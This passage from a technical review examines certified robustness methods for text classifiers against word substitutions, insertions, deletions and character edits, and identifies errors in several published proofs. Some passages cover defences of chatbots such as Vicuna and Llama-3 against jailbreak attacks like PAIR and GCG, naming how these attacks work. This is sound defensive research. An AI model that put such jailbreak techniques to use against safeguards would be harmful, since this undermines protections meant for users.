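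*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the same work, lists the masking rate chosen for each number of changes. The model filled the gaps only at rates of 20%, 30% and 50%, where the proof can certify practically no changed word. These rates worked best for changes of up to 4% on SST-2 and 2% on AG News, which is less than one word in a text of average length. From one changed word upwards, the best rates were 70% to 90%, where the method deletes the masks. So the gain in certificates for at least one changed word seems to come from removing a symbol that confuses Alpaca, not from the model's guesses.

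Filling in the masked words helps against attacks. With 5% of the words masked, it raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from RanMASK's 52.5% to 64.5% on SST-2 and from 58.0% to 70.0% on AG News, using the same model. It also raised clean accuracy on SST-2 from 84% to 90%.

Ji and colleagues also used self-denoising against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot comply with a harmful request. They tested it on 50 harmful requests to Vicuna, an open chatbot, with ten copies of each prompt. Against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, the undefended chatbot recognised and refused 28% of the requests. It refused 66% when 30% of the words were masked, and 68% when the gaps were then filled in. Under RanMASK, which leaves the gaps unfilled, the chatbot sometimes replied that it did not understand, and Ji and colleagues did not count this as a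 successful defence. Neither the masking rate nor the number of copies would support a certificate here.

A separate model can also fill in the masked words. In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) mask 30% of the words, fill them in with a BERT model trained on similar texts, and pass the results to a separate BERT classifier that was not trained to classify masked texts. The proof still holds for the same reason as before, but at this masking rate it cannot certify even one replacement.

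### Filtering the copies

CluCERT, which Wang and colleagues published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, goes further and counts only the votes from the largest cluster of copies with similar meanings. In the experiments, it also discards copies whose meaning differs too much from the input's.

A filter of this kind breaks the proof, even apart from the earlier problem that synonyms, unlike masks, can reveal the word they replaced. The overlap argument requires that any copy both texts can produce counts the same way for both. Suppose 90% of the copies are common to the original and the altered text, and half of these vote for A and half for B. If the filter keeps only the A copies for the original and only the B copies for the altered text, the vote changes from unanimous for A to unanimous for B, although D is only 0.1.

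A filter whose decision on each copy depended only on that copy, not on the input or the other copies, would be easier to repair. One could count the discarded copies as votes for an extra label, and the usual proof would apply. CluCERT instead removes them from the total, which raises the top label's share. With clustering, whether a copy is kept also depends on all the others, but the Clopper–Pearson bound assumes independent votes.

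Wang and colleagues prove that clustering enlarges the certified radius, but they assume that the filter raises the top label's score on the original text and lowers all the others, and that the limit on how far an attack can move the scores stays the same. The second assumption needs a proof. They also replace their β, which they define as a worst case, with the score on the original text, as RanMASK does.

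Shortening the input causes another problem, because the radius counts changes to the shortened text, while an attacker edits the full text. Changing one word may make the language model keep different words, so the shortened versions can differ in several places.

Removing the clustering lowered the average radius by only 0.07 words on SST-2, to 1.51, and by 0.13 on AG News, to 3.38. RanMASK's average radii on the same shortened texts were 1.24 and 2.78. The attack results, which do not depend on the proof, are more encouraging. On AG News with Vicuna, TextBugger succeeded in 29.8% of cases against CluCERT, 34.4% against self-denoising and 47.1% against RanMASK. CluCERT was also about 6.8 times as fast as self-denoising because it looks up synonyms instead of generating them with a language model.

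### Random subsets of a prompt

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies masking to whole prompts for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from 2024. The method leaves the system prompt and formatting intact because the attacker cannot change them. It keeps a random subset of the tokens in the user's message and stops the model from attending to the rest. It repeats this up to 100,000 times and takes a majority vote on whether the request is safe or harmful. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tune the model on such subsets so that it learns to judge a request from fragments.

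Let P be the chance that a subset contains no altered token, so P = 1 − D. The printed theorem certifies a prediction if the top label's lead over the other label exceeds

1 − 2P.

The derivation underneath leads instead to the usual rule that the lead must exceed 2D, which is

2 − 2P.

The paper's proof reaches this result in its second-to-last step but then states the theorem with 1 − 2P. A later proposition has the correct form, but the algorithm that computes the radii uses the wrong one.

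In the text of 20 words with two kept and six changed, P is 0.479. Because of the slip, the printed test requires a lead of only 0.042, so a vote of 53% to 47% would pass. But the attacker can influence 52% of the copies, enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. A lead can never exceed 1, so the correct condition can be met only if P is above one half. When the method keeps 70% of the tokens, changing a single token lowers P to 0.3.

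The table compares the reported radii with the largest radii that the correct condition allows for a long prompt. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest provable radius | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

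Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the tokens, but the method certifies nothing at that setting. The reported radii do not even follow from the printed test. With 70% of tokens kept, 100,000 unanimous votes and the stated error rate of 0.001, the test gives a radius of at most seven changed tokens, but the paper reports a median of 8 and, in another table, an average of 14.6. The paper also describes benign accuracy as accuracy on MMLU, but reports it for this setting as 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another.

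The theorem also covers only substitutions, although the paper's threat model includes insertions and deletions. GCG, the main attack in the experiments, usually appends a string of tokens to the request. Cheng and colleagues report that keeping 70% of the tokens cut GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%. The defence may well be useful, but this result covers only one attack and isn't backed by a valid certificate.

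## Certifying insertions, deletions and reordering

Masking and synonym noise both preserve a text's length, so neither can certify a prediction against inserted or deleted words. Every masked copy of "the plot is dull" has four symbols. If an attacker inserts a word to make it "the whole plot is dull", every masked copy has five. The two texts share no masked copies, so D = 1 in the overlap argument and even a unanimous vote gives no certificate. Padding or cutting both texts to the same length does not help, because the inserted word shifts every later word by one place. One insertion near the start of a 200-word review therefore counts as nearly 200 substitutions, while the masking certificates of the previous section cover about a dozen at most.

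Attacks that insert words are common. BAE-Insert puts a blank into the text and uses BERT to fill it, and SynonymInsert adds synonyms of words already there. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the altered texts from successful attacks of both kinds, along with the originals. GPT-3.5 rated 66% to 89% of the altered texts as having the same meaning as the original, depending on the attack and the dataset.

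The Text-CRS method treats word order separately from the words themselves. Random deletion, a method from a second group, does not use fixed positions.

### Word vectors plus an order

Text-CRS fits each text into n slots, cutting long texts and padding short ones with blanks. It represents the text by its word vectors and their positions. A substitution changes only a vector, while a reordering changes only positions. A deletion turns a vector into a blank and moves the blank to the end. An insertion replaces the vector in the last slot with that of the new word, then moves the new vector to the chosen place. Insertions and deletions therefore need two guarantees each, one for the vectors and one for the order. Below, p_A is the score of the top label and p_B that of the runner-up.

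The noise that Text-CRS uses for substitutions, already compared with SAFER's, makes a synonym less likely by a factor of e^ε with each step down the similarity list, where ε is 5 divided by the length of the list. The combined rank of the attacker's replacements may be at most the larger of

ln(p_A / p_B) / 2ε and −ln(1 − p_A + p_B) / ε.

With lists of 250 synonyms and scores of 0.99 and 0.01, the limit is 195, so the attacker could replace 48 words with their fourth-closest synonyms. The formula is correct if replacing a word only shifts the noise a few steps along the same list. But the list of neighbours for "excellent" may differ from the list for "good", and the formula has no term for this mismatch, which SAFER accounts for with its overlap q.

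For reordering, the noise shuffles words within groups of λ words. The certificate adds up how many places each word has moved, and the total may be at most

λ × (p_A − p_B).

With groups of 50 words and a lead of 0.8, the limit is 40, which allows two words 20 places apart to swap.

For insertions, the noise shuffles the whole text and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the word vectors. The guarantee for the vectors is the one that Cohen and colleagues proved for images:

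radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the radius is about 3.8σ. Large values of σ make the words hard to recognise. At σ = 1.5, BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews was only 50%. Starting from a model already trained with weak noise raised it to 84%.

For deletions, the noise again shuffles the whole text and also blanks each word with probability p. The certificate covers δ deletions if

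C(z, δ) ≤ p_A / p_B,

where z is the largest number of blanks whose probability is at most p_B. For texts of ordinary length, z is simply n. In a frame of 43 words, one deletion then requires p_A to be 43 times p_B, which means a score of 0.977 when there are two labels.

Zhang and colleagues certified 500 texts from each of three datasets, using 100,000 copies of each text. The table shows the results for BERT at the weakest and strongest noise they tried. The clean accuracy was measured on the full test sets with an ordinarily trained BERT, so a certified figure can exceed it.

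| Dataset | Clean | Noise | Substitution | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7% | weak | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| | | strong | 91.2% | 94.4% | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Amazon | 94.4% | weak | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| | | strong | 87.6% | 93.8% | 89.0% | 88.6% |
| IMDB | 91.5% | weak | 89.6% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| | | strong | 78.8% | 91.8% | 84.0% | 89.2% |

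The table gives no radius for these certified accuracies. They apparently count every text with a correct and statistically secure vote, however small its radius. Separate plots show the accuracy falling as the required radius grows. The table therefore shows how well the classifiers tolerate the noise, but not how many words an attacker could insert or delete without changing the prediction.

Zhang and colleagues also collected altered texts that had fooled an undefended model. Averaged over datasets and models, Text-CRS certified the correct label for 79.3% of the SynonymInsert texts and 77.1% of the BAE-Insert texts. SAFER, whose certificate does not cover insertions, still labelled 71.8% and 75.7% correctly. The attacks targeted another model, so these figures are weak evidence of how Text-CRS would perform against an attacker who targets it directly.

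### Whether Text-CRS covers a single edit

Huang and colleagues, who developed random deletion, object that these certificates do not guarantee robustness to even one arbitrary edit. Suppose a text fills all n slots and an attacker deletes its first word. The other n − 1 words each move forward one place, and the resulting blank moves n − 1 places to the end, for a total of 2(n − 1) places. The certified limit for reordering is at most n, even for a unanimous vote. In a 100-word text, the total is 198 places and the limit is at most 100. Huang and colleagues conclude that the certified edit distance is zero whenever n is greater than 2, so they left Text-CRS out of their experiments.

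The calculation is correct for the worst case, but later deletions have less effect. Deleting word k can reduce the vote margin by 2(n − k), so a near-unanimous vote is enough to certify the prediction against deletions in the second half of the text. A text that fills less than half of its frame can be certified against a deletion anywhere.

For deletions, the objection applies only to the formula, not to the noise. Text-CRS shuffles the whole text when it certifies insertions and deletions. After a complete shuffle, all orders of the same words produce the same copies, so reordering them cannot change the vote. Zhang and colleagues' own theorem for combining the two guarantees assumes this kind of noise. One could therefore drop the limit on reordering and apply the overlap argument to the blanks alone. With a blanking rate of 0.7, the deleted word is already blank in 70% of the original's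 copies, and any score above 0.65 would certify one deletion.

Text-CRS does not certify against every insertion. An inserted word can be any word, so the certified radius for word vectors would have to be at least the largest distance between any two of them. Huang and colleagues find that the radii reported for Text-CRS are smaller than that, so the certificate covers an insertion only if the new vector lies close enough to the one it overwrites.

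Complete shuffling prevents the smoothed classifier from using word order, so the classifier has to give the same label to "not bad, just good" and "not good, just bad", which have opposite meanings.

### Why deleting words is enough

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes copies of a text by deleting each word independently with probability p and closing the gaps, then classifies the copies. Because the copies vary in length, texts of different lengths can produce the same copy.

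The proof uses the longest common subsequence of the original and altered texts, which is the longest sequence of words that can be obtained from both by deleting words. If an attacker changes "the plot is dull" to "the plot was dull", this subsequence is "the plot dull". The noise deletes "is" from the original with probability p, and "was" from the altered text with the same probability. In both cases "the plot dull" remains, and the noise then deletes words from it in the same way. The two texts therefore share at least a fraction p of their copies, so D is at most 1 − p. With r substitutions, the noise must delete r words from each text to reach the common subsequence, so D is at most 1 − p^r.

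Insertions work the same way. If the attacker changes "the plot is dull" to "the whole plot is dull", the noise deletes "whole" with probability p, and the other words are the original text. If the attacker deletes a word instead, the original produces the same copies as the altered text whenever the noise deletes that word.

For an attack with s substitutions, i insertions and d deletions, the general bound is

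score after the attack ≥ p^(i−d) × (score − 1 + p^(s+d)).

The term in brackets is the least support for the label among copies of the original that contain only words shared by both texts. The factor in front adjusts for the difference in length, since a longer text needs more deletions to produce the same copy.

For a fixed number of edits r, the bound is lowest when all of them are substitutions. The certificate for edit distance is therefore the same as for substitutions alone. The label is safe as long as score − 1 + p^r stays above one half, which gives

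r ≤ log(1.5 − score) / log p.

With p = 0.9 and a score of 0.98, six edits leave a score of at least 0.511, so the certificate covers them. Seven could lower it to 0.458. The next table gives the limits for the same p and score when the attacker can make only one kind of edit.

| The attacker may only | Condition | Edits covered |
|---|---|---|
| substitute | 0.98 − 1 + 0.9^r > 0.5 | 6 |
| insert | 0.98 × 0.9^r > 0.5 | 6 |
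| delete | (0.98 − 1 + 0.9^r) / 0.9^r > 0.5 | 30 |

Deletions do the least harm because many copies of the original already lack the deleted words. These limits apply to a clean text that somebody may alter later. When an operator certifies a received text, the limits for insertion and deletion swap, because recovering the original means deleting any inserted words and restoring any deleted ones, as described in the first section. If a received email has the same score, inserting up to 30 words cannot have changed its label, nor can deleting up to six.

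The bound also covers reordering. Moving a word counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion, but it shortens the longest common subsequence by only one word and leaves the length unchanged. It therefore affects the bound no more than a substitution does, however far the word moves. In the example, the attacker could move six words anywhere in the text. Text-CRS's rule, by contrast, counts how many positions each word moves.

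The certificate is not tight, so the true radius may be larger than the certified one. A tight bound would require the exact probability of each copy under both texts, which is intractable to compute because many different deletion patterns can produce the same copy. The proof instead pairs the patterns it can match and uses a worst-case bound for the rest.

### Malware as a first test

Huang and colleagues first tested the method on malware detection, with a neural network called MalConv that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs. An attacker can easily insert bytes into a program, so certificates for substitutions alone are of little use. The table shows the results on the Sleipnir2 dataset, where MalConv had a clean accuracy of 98.9% without smoothing. The last column gives the largest radius the method could prove, which requires a unanimous vote.

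| Share of bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median radius, in bytes | Largest provable radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

At every deletion rate, the median radius is at or near the largest possible value. The votes on most files are close to unanimous, so the radius depends almost entirely on the deletion rate. The files are large enough to tolerate extreme rates. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, certified accuracy was 91% for edits of up to 128 bytes.

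A radius of 137 bytes is only 0.06% of the median file size, but it can still matter because many detection tools match short patterns. When Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of hand-written detection rules on a sample of programs, 83% of the matches were triggered by fewer than 128 bytes. Smoothing reduced clean accuracy much more on a second dataset, VTFeed, from 98.9% to 86.9% at a deletion rate of 99%.

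Huang and colleagues also showed how to strengthen the guarantee for one label, which would also be useful for spam filters. Suppose the system labels a file malicious as soon as 10% of its copies look malicious. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, a file with a unanimous malicious vote is guaranteed to keep its label under any 459 byte edits, because 0.995^459 is just above 0.1, but a file with a unanimous harmless vote is guaranteed to keep its label under only 21. This is often a worthwhile tradeoff, because attackers have little reason to make harmless files look malicious. By moving the threshold, they raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes with the same accuracy.

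### CERT-ED: from bytes to words

*CERT-ED* applies random deletion to words, with RoBERTa as the base classifier. For tasks with several labels, its new theorem compares the top label's probability with the runner-up's instead of with one half. By the 2D rule from the first section, the prediction is safe if the top label leads by more than 2(1 − p^r).

Huang and colleagues compared CERT-ED with RanMASK on the four datasets mentioned earlier and on SatNews, which consists of satirical and genuine news articles. The noise rate is the share of words that CERT-ED deletes or RanMASK masks.

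| Dataset, average length, noise rate | RanMASK: clean | RanMASK: median radius | CERT-ED: clean | CERT-ED: median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 38 words, 80% | 93.9% | 2 | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB, 231 words, 90% | 86.9% | 2 | 88.3% | 2 |
| SpamAssassin, 228 words, 90% | 97.7% | 6 | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN, 270 words, 90% | 97.9% | 6 | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews, 385 words, 95% | 90.1% | 7 | 92.1% | 8 |

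On the four datasets with longer texts, CERT-ED has slightly higher clean accuracy than RanMASK and a radius at least as large, and its radius also covers insertions and deletions. RanMASK does better on AG News, where it also has the larger median radius at a noise rate of 90%, four words against three. This is probably because masks preserve the length of the text and the positions of the visible words, which helps when few words are left. In long texts, the many mask symbols may confuse the classifier.

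CERT-ED is also faster, because its copies are shorter. Certifying a SpamAssassin email with 5,000 copies took 3.3 seconds, compared with 13.9 for RanMASK.

Higher deletion rates allow larger radii, but how much of this an actual classifier can use depends on the task.

| Words deleted | Largest provable radius | SpamAssassin: clean | SpamAssassin: median radius | IMDB: clean | IMDB: median radius |
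|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 98.5% | 1 | 93.2% | 1 |
| 80% | 3 | 97.8% | 3 | 89.6% | 1 |
| 90% | 6 | 97.8% | 6 | 88.3% | 2 |
| 95% | 13 | 97.8% | 10 | 85.6% | 3 |
| 99% | 68 | 84.2% | 25 | 68.0% | 6 |

At a deletion rate of 99%, an average email has two or three words left, and the spam filter is still right 84% of the time. On AG News, where most copies would be empty at that rate, accuracy drops to 25%, the same as guessing among four topics.

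The radii for sentiment are small partly because of the task. Huang and colleagues, in their work on malware, give the example "He likes cat", which is one substitution away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". If a classifier is certified at radius one on that sentence, it must give all three the same label, so at least one label is wrong. A longer review contains other evidence, but a radius large enough to cover every word that expresses the reviewer's opinion would still be undesirable.

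### Counting the covered texts

A radius of six substitutions is a different guarantee from a radius of six edits of any kind, so Huang and colleagues compare certificates by the number of texts each one covers, assuming a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens. They call this number the certified cardinality and report its base-10 logarithm. The count is exact for RanMASK, but for edit distance they use a lower bound that is usually too low by about a factor of ten.

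A 100-word text has 100 × 50,264 variants with one substituted word, or about 5 million. One insertion gives about another 5 million, and one deletion at most 100. Each further edit multiplies the total by a few million, so the base-10 logarithm of the total grows by about seven per edit and is roughly proportional to the radius. On SatNews, the median logarithm was 47.1 for RanMASK and 54.8 for CERT-ED. This difference of nearly eight orders of magnitude corresponds to one extra edit in CERT-ED's radius.

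The number of certified texts barely reflects the main advantage of the edit-distance certificate, which is that it covers insertions. On IMDB, both methods have a median radius of two, and CERT-ED's median count is only about three times RanMASK's, even though only CERT-ED's guarantee covers an attacker who inserts a single word. The count also gives all texts equal weight, although most variants with several random tokens are gibberish that no attacker would send.

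### Matching the deletion rate to the length

A fixed deletion rate suits some texts better than others. At 90%, a 30-word message keeps three words and a 1,000-word article keeps 100, which is probably more than the classifier needs. AdaptDel, which Huang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in late 2025, sets the rate by the length n of the text:

deletion rate = the larger of p_min and 1 − k/n.

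Here p_min is the minimum deletion rate and k is the average number of words that remain in a long text. On SpamAssassin, when p_min is 90%, k is 23. The deletion rate is then 90% for a 100-word email and 95% for a 460-word email. The higher rate roughly doubles the largest radius provable from a unanimous vote.

The earlier proof no longer works because it relies on a fixed deletion rate, at which all copies containing only words shared by both texts change in probability by the same factor, p^(i−d). When the rate depends on length, inserting a word also changes the rate for every other word. In the 460-word email, one insertion raises the rate from 95% to 95.011%. Copies that keep more words then lose more probability, so a copy with 40 words loses about 4% more than one with 23. The votes for the top label might come mostly from the copies that lose the most, and we can't tell from the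 score alone whether they do.

Huang and colleagues therefore work out the worst distribution of votes that fits the observed score. They group the copies by the number of words kept, then assign the votes for the top label first to the groups that lose the most probability, until the votes add up to that score. This is a version of the knapsack problem, the problem of finding the best way to fill a bag with items of different weights and values. A similar calculation gives an upper bound on the runner-up's score.

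The bounds depend only on the score, the two lengths and the length of the longest common subsequence, so the procedure doesn't have to check every altered text. It checks every combination of substitution, insertion and deletion counts that adds up to r. For six edits there are 28 combinations. The procedure increases the radius until one combination fails, and this search takes less than 5% of the total running time.

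A second version, AdaptDel+, chooses k by search instead of by a formula. It sorts training texts into groups by length and finds, for each group, the number of remaining words that gives the largest radius at a chosen certified accuracy, 75% on most of the datasets. The search took 8 to 12 hours per dataset on one graphics card.

### What 30 orders of magnitude amount to

The headline result is that, on SpamAssassin and LUN, AdaptDel+ improves the median number of covered texts by up to 30 orders of magnitude over a fixed deletion rate of 90%. The gain is real but far less dramatic than a factor of 10^30 suggests, because each additional edit multiplies the number of covered texts by about 10^7. The improvement therefore amounts to four or five more edits, which raises the median radius from six words to about eleven.

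Most of it also comes from deleting more words, which a fixed deletion rate can do as well. The earlier CERT-ED experiments included a fixed rate of 95%, shown in the second row. "Covered" is the median logarithm of the number of covered texts.

| Deletion rate | SpamAssassin: clean | SpamAssassin: covered | LUN: clean | LUN: covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 90% | 97.8% | 38.7 | 98.2% | 37.7 |
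| Fixed at 95% | 97.8% | 67.0 | 96.1% | 61.4 |
| AdaptDel, minimum 90% | 97.7% | 38.8 | 97.9% | 38.9 |
| AdaptDel, minimum 95% | 97.7% | 69.8 | 96.2% | 65.7 |
| AdaptDel+ | 96.9% | 72.7 | 95.1% | 66.9 |

Raising the fixed rate from 90% to 95% adds 28 orders of magnitude on SpamAssassin and 24 on LUN. AdaptDel+ adds another five to six orders of magnitude, which is less than one edit, and loses about a point of clean accuracy. At the same minimum rate of 95%, AdaptDel gains three to four orders of magnitude over the fixed rate and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged.

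On IMDB reviews, the median logarithm was 14.5 with a fixed rate of 90%, 14.8 with AdaptDel and 14.0 with AdaptDel+. (The paper's main comparison mislabels the IMDB results as SpamAssassin and the SpamAssassin results as Yelp, so the figures here follow its second set of results, which is labeled correctly.) On Yelp reviews with five possible star ratings, the median was zero for every method, so at least half of the texts have no certificate.

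A variable rate should help with long texts, but a median over all texts can hide that benefit. On IMDB, AdaptDel raised the average radius from 2.35 to 2.86 words, with most of the improvement in the longest quarter of the reviews. The radius also increased for the longest Yelp reviews. In the shortest quarter of LUN, AdaptDel+ did worse than the fixed rate, possibly because its search for the best k was unstable.

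### Results under insertion attacks

CERT-ED certifies insertions, but on IMDB it was less accurate than RanMASK, a masking method, under two attacks that use insertions. Huang and colleagues ran BAE-I, which inserts words, and Clare, which combines insertions with other edits, and stopped each attack after ten minutes. They suspected that the time limit had favoured RanMASK, because it is slower and an attack can try fewer texts against it in ten minutes. On AG News, Clare made an average of 8,891 queries against CERT-ED and 4,253 against RanMASK.

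The experiments in *AdaptDel* support this explanation. They allowed two hours per text and at most 3,000 queries to any model, so speed mattered much less. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training that provides no certificate.

| IMDB, accuracy under attack | BAE-I, 10 minutes | BAE-I, 3,000 queries | Clare, 10 minutes | Clare, 3,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 81.9% | 68.0% | 85.5% | 68.0% |
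| CERT-ED | 71.1% | 69.0% | 82.3% | 67.5% |
| AdaptDel | | 66.0% | | 66.5% |
| FreeLB | | 73.0% | | 73.5% |

When RanMASK and CERT-ED use the same number of queries, the gap between them disappears. AdaptDel is no better than either, and Huang and colleagues say its only advantage is in provable security. The later runs used only 200 texts per dataset, so differences of a few points mean little. FreeLB did slightly better than all three smoothing methods here. But under BERT-Attack, which substitutes words, its accuracy dropped to 6%, while CERT-ED kept 58%.

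## LipsLev: a classifier with limited sensitivity to character edits

Random deletion certifies a text against insertions, deletions and substitutions, but it takes thousands of runs of the model per text, whereas LipsLev takes one. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) developed LipsLev in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* for small convolutional networks that read a text one character at a time. LipsLev counts edits to characters, not words.

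A single-character edit can be enough to make an ordinary classifier mislabel a text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give examples from a BERT model that classifies an item about Spanish elections as world news with full confidence. When "Elections" becomes "E2lections", the model classifies the item as science and technology with a score of 0.986. Changing "today's" to "todaK's" in a basketball report changes the model's label from sports to world news.

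### From a lead to a number of edits

The Lipschitz constant of a function, named after a nineteenth-century German mathematician, is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Here the unit is one character edit and the output is the lead, the top label's score minus a rival's. If g(S) is the lead on a text S and G is its Lipschitz constant, then for every other text S′

|g(S) − g(S′)| ≤ G × (edit distance between S and S′).

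So k edits cannot change the label if g(S) is greater than k × G for every rival. With G = 1, a lead of 2.5 is still at least 0.5 after two edits, but three edits could reduce it to −0.5.

G depends only on the network's weights, so it can be computed in advance. Certifying a text then takes a single run of the network to find the lead. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of image classifiers built on this principle. The researchers point out that a small constant is useless on its own, because if the network's leads are also tiny, its certificates are correct but their radii are close to zero.

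### Following an edit through the layers

The network's first layer replaces each character with a vector, and later layers produce sequences of vectors that no longer correspond to characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measure edits to these sequences with the ERP distance, a 2004 extension of edit distance. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its size to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the size of their difference. The distance is the smallest total for any series of such steps that turns one sequence into the other. For the sequences (3, 1) and (3, 0.5, 1) it is 0.5, from inserting the middle number. Comparing them place by place would give 1.5, with 0.5 from the second place and 1 from the third.

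The first layer's constant, M(E), is the largest size of any character's vector or of the difference between any two of these vectors. One edit to the text changes the sequence of vectors by at most M(E).

A convolution slides a window of q neighbouring vectors along the text and multiplies the vector at each place in the window by its own weight matrix. The constant that the paper assigns to it is

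M(K) = |K_1| + |K_2| + … + |K_q|,

where |K_i| is the most that the i-th matrix can enlarge a vector. As the window slides past an altered vector, that vector meets each matrix once. The ReLU that follows never increases a distance.

The network then adds up the vectors at all positions. Each insertion, deletion or replacement moves this sum by at most its own cost, so the sum moves by at most the ERP distance. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the summed vector, and the constant for the lead is the size of the difference between the two labels' weights. G is the product of all these constants, with one M(K) for every convolution.

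If the three constants of a one-convolution network are 2, 3 and 0.5, then G = 3 and a lead of 7.5 survives two edits. Dividing each layer by its constant gives a network with G = 1 and a lead of 2.5, which also survives two edits, so rescaling a finished network does not help it survive more edits. LipsLev divides during training because otherwise training could increase the leads simply by enlarging the weights, which would also increase G. With the division, training can increase a lead only by separating the labels further relative to the worst possible edit.

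### Insertions can exceed the limit

The paper's theorem is correct for substitutions, but its constant is too small for insertions and deletions. A small example is enough to break it. Represent the letter a by 1 and b by 0, so M(E) = 1. Take one filter of width ten with the weights

1, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0, −1, 1, −1, 1,

followed by a ReLU. The absolute values add up to 8, so by the theorem one edit can change the summed output by at most 8.

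In a text that repeats "ab" ten times, every full window has an a in every other place. The weights at those places cancel, so each full window gives zero. Inserting one b in the middle shifts the letters after it by one place, and four of the windows that span the insertion then give 2, 4, 4 and 2. The other full windows still give zero after the ReLU, and the incomplete windows at the ends of the text give the same values as before, so the sum changes by 12. Deleting the extra b reverses this change, so deletions can exceed the limit too.

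The theorem's bound accounts for the inserted letter but not for the letters that the insertion shifts by one place within each window. Wider filters make the error worse. If the same pattern has 18 weights, an insertion in a long enough text changes the sum by 40, but the theorem's bound is 16.

After LipsLev's division by 8, the insertion in the first example changes the score by 1.5, while the certificate assumes a change of at most 1. A lead of 1.2 would therefore pass the test for one edit, even though one insertion could overturn it. A sound constant would have to account for the shifted letters, which would shrink the certified radii.

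Brau and colleagues warn about this kind of error in general. A certificate divides the lead by the constant, so underestimating the constant inflates the radius. The power method, a common way to compute the size of a weight matrix, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early also inflates the radius. Brau and colleagues also describe flaws in the software for a certified image classifier. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a distance where attacks found more errors than that figure allows.

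### Certified accuracy on AG News

Abad Rocamora and colleagues report "verified accuracy", which is certified accuracy if the theorem holds. They trained networks using three ways of measuring a vector's size. They tested each network against Charmer, an attack that edits characters, and also on every variant one edit away from each text.

| Size of a vector | Clean | One edit: every variant tested | One edit: intervals | One edit: LipsLev | Two edits: under Charmer | Two edits: LipsLev |
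|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| largest coordinate | 65.23% | 47.87% | 27.77% | 32.33% | 32.97% | 11.60% |
| sum of absolute coordinates | 69.63% | 54.43% | 18.93% | 34.50% | 37.77% | 12.53% |
| ordinary length | 74.80% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |

The best network has a certified accuracy of 38.80% at one edit, but its true robust accuracy is 62.07%. For more than 23% of the texts, the network is correct under every possible one-character edit but LipsLev cannot prove it. These totals are no evidence that the faulty constant produced false certificates at one edit, but they don't rule out individual cases. The certified accuracy of 13.93% at two edits has not been checked against true robust accuracy, and it is proved only for substitutions.

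Charmer is a strong attack on these networks. With one edit, it reduces the best network's accuracy to 62.20%, almost exactly the true robust accuracy, so the 46.47% it reaches with two edits is probably also close to the true value. If so, about a third of all texts are robust to two edits but the proof fails to certify them.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues developed the interval method in 2019 for symbol substitutions. It does worse than LipsLev here, but the comparison favours LipsLev because both methods certify the same networks, which were trained for small Lipschitz constants rather than narrow intervals.

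LipsLev's speed advantage is clearer. For the best network, LipsLev took 0.0097 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for exhaustive testing and 32 seconds for the interval method, making it about 3,000 times as fast. The paper's claimed speedup of four orders of magnitude holds for the other two networks, which LipsLev certified in about 0.0015 seconds, but not for the best network, which produced the headline accuracies. Certification using the ordinary length is probably slower because it requires the largest singular value of each weight matrix, while the other two measures need only sums of absolute values.

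LipsLev was also the only method that could certify two edits. Exhaustive testing ran out of time, because a 200-character text with an alphabet of 70 has about 28,000 variants at one edit and roughly 400 million at two. The interval method computes its bounds by adding up the effects of separate substitutions, which no longer works once an insertion shifts the letters after it.

### Why the certificates run out so quickly

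In the table, the best network correctly classifies about 36% of the texts with a lead too small to certify even one edit. Another 25% have a lead large enough to certify one edit but not two, and 14% have a lead large enough for two. The certified share therefore falls by almost two thirds from one edit to two, while accuracy under Charmer falls by only a quarter.

LipsLev uses the same bound for every edit, based on the worst possible edit to any text. That edit would have to swap the two characters with the most different vectors, change the output of every window in the most harmful direction, and have all of those changes favour the same rival label. A typical typo has a much smaller effect. Linear bounds for transformers are computed separately for each text, so they can be tighter when the context limits an edit's effect.

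Multiplying the layers' constants adds to the problem. If a realistic edit causes half the change that each layer's constant allows, the total change is a quarter of the overall bound after two layers and an eighth after three. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that deeper networks did worse, so adding layers is not an easy way to improve the low clean accuracy. The best network reaches 74.8% on AG News, far below BERT's roughly 94%, although BERT is a much larger model.

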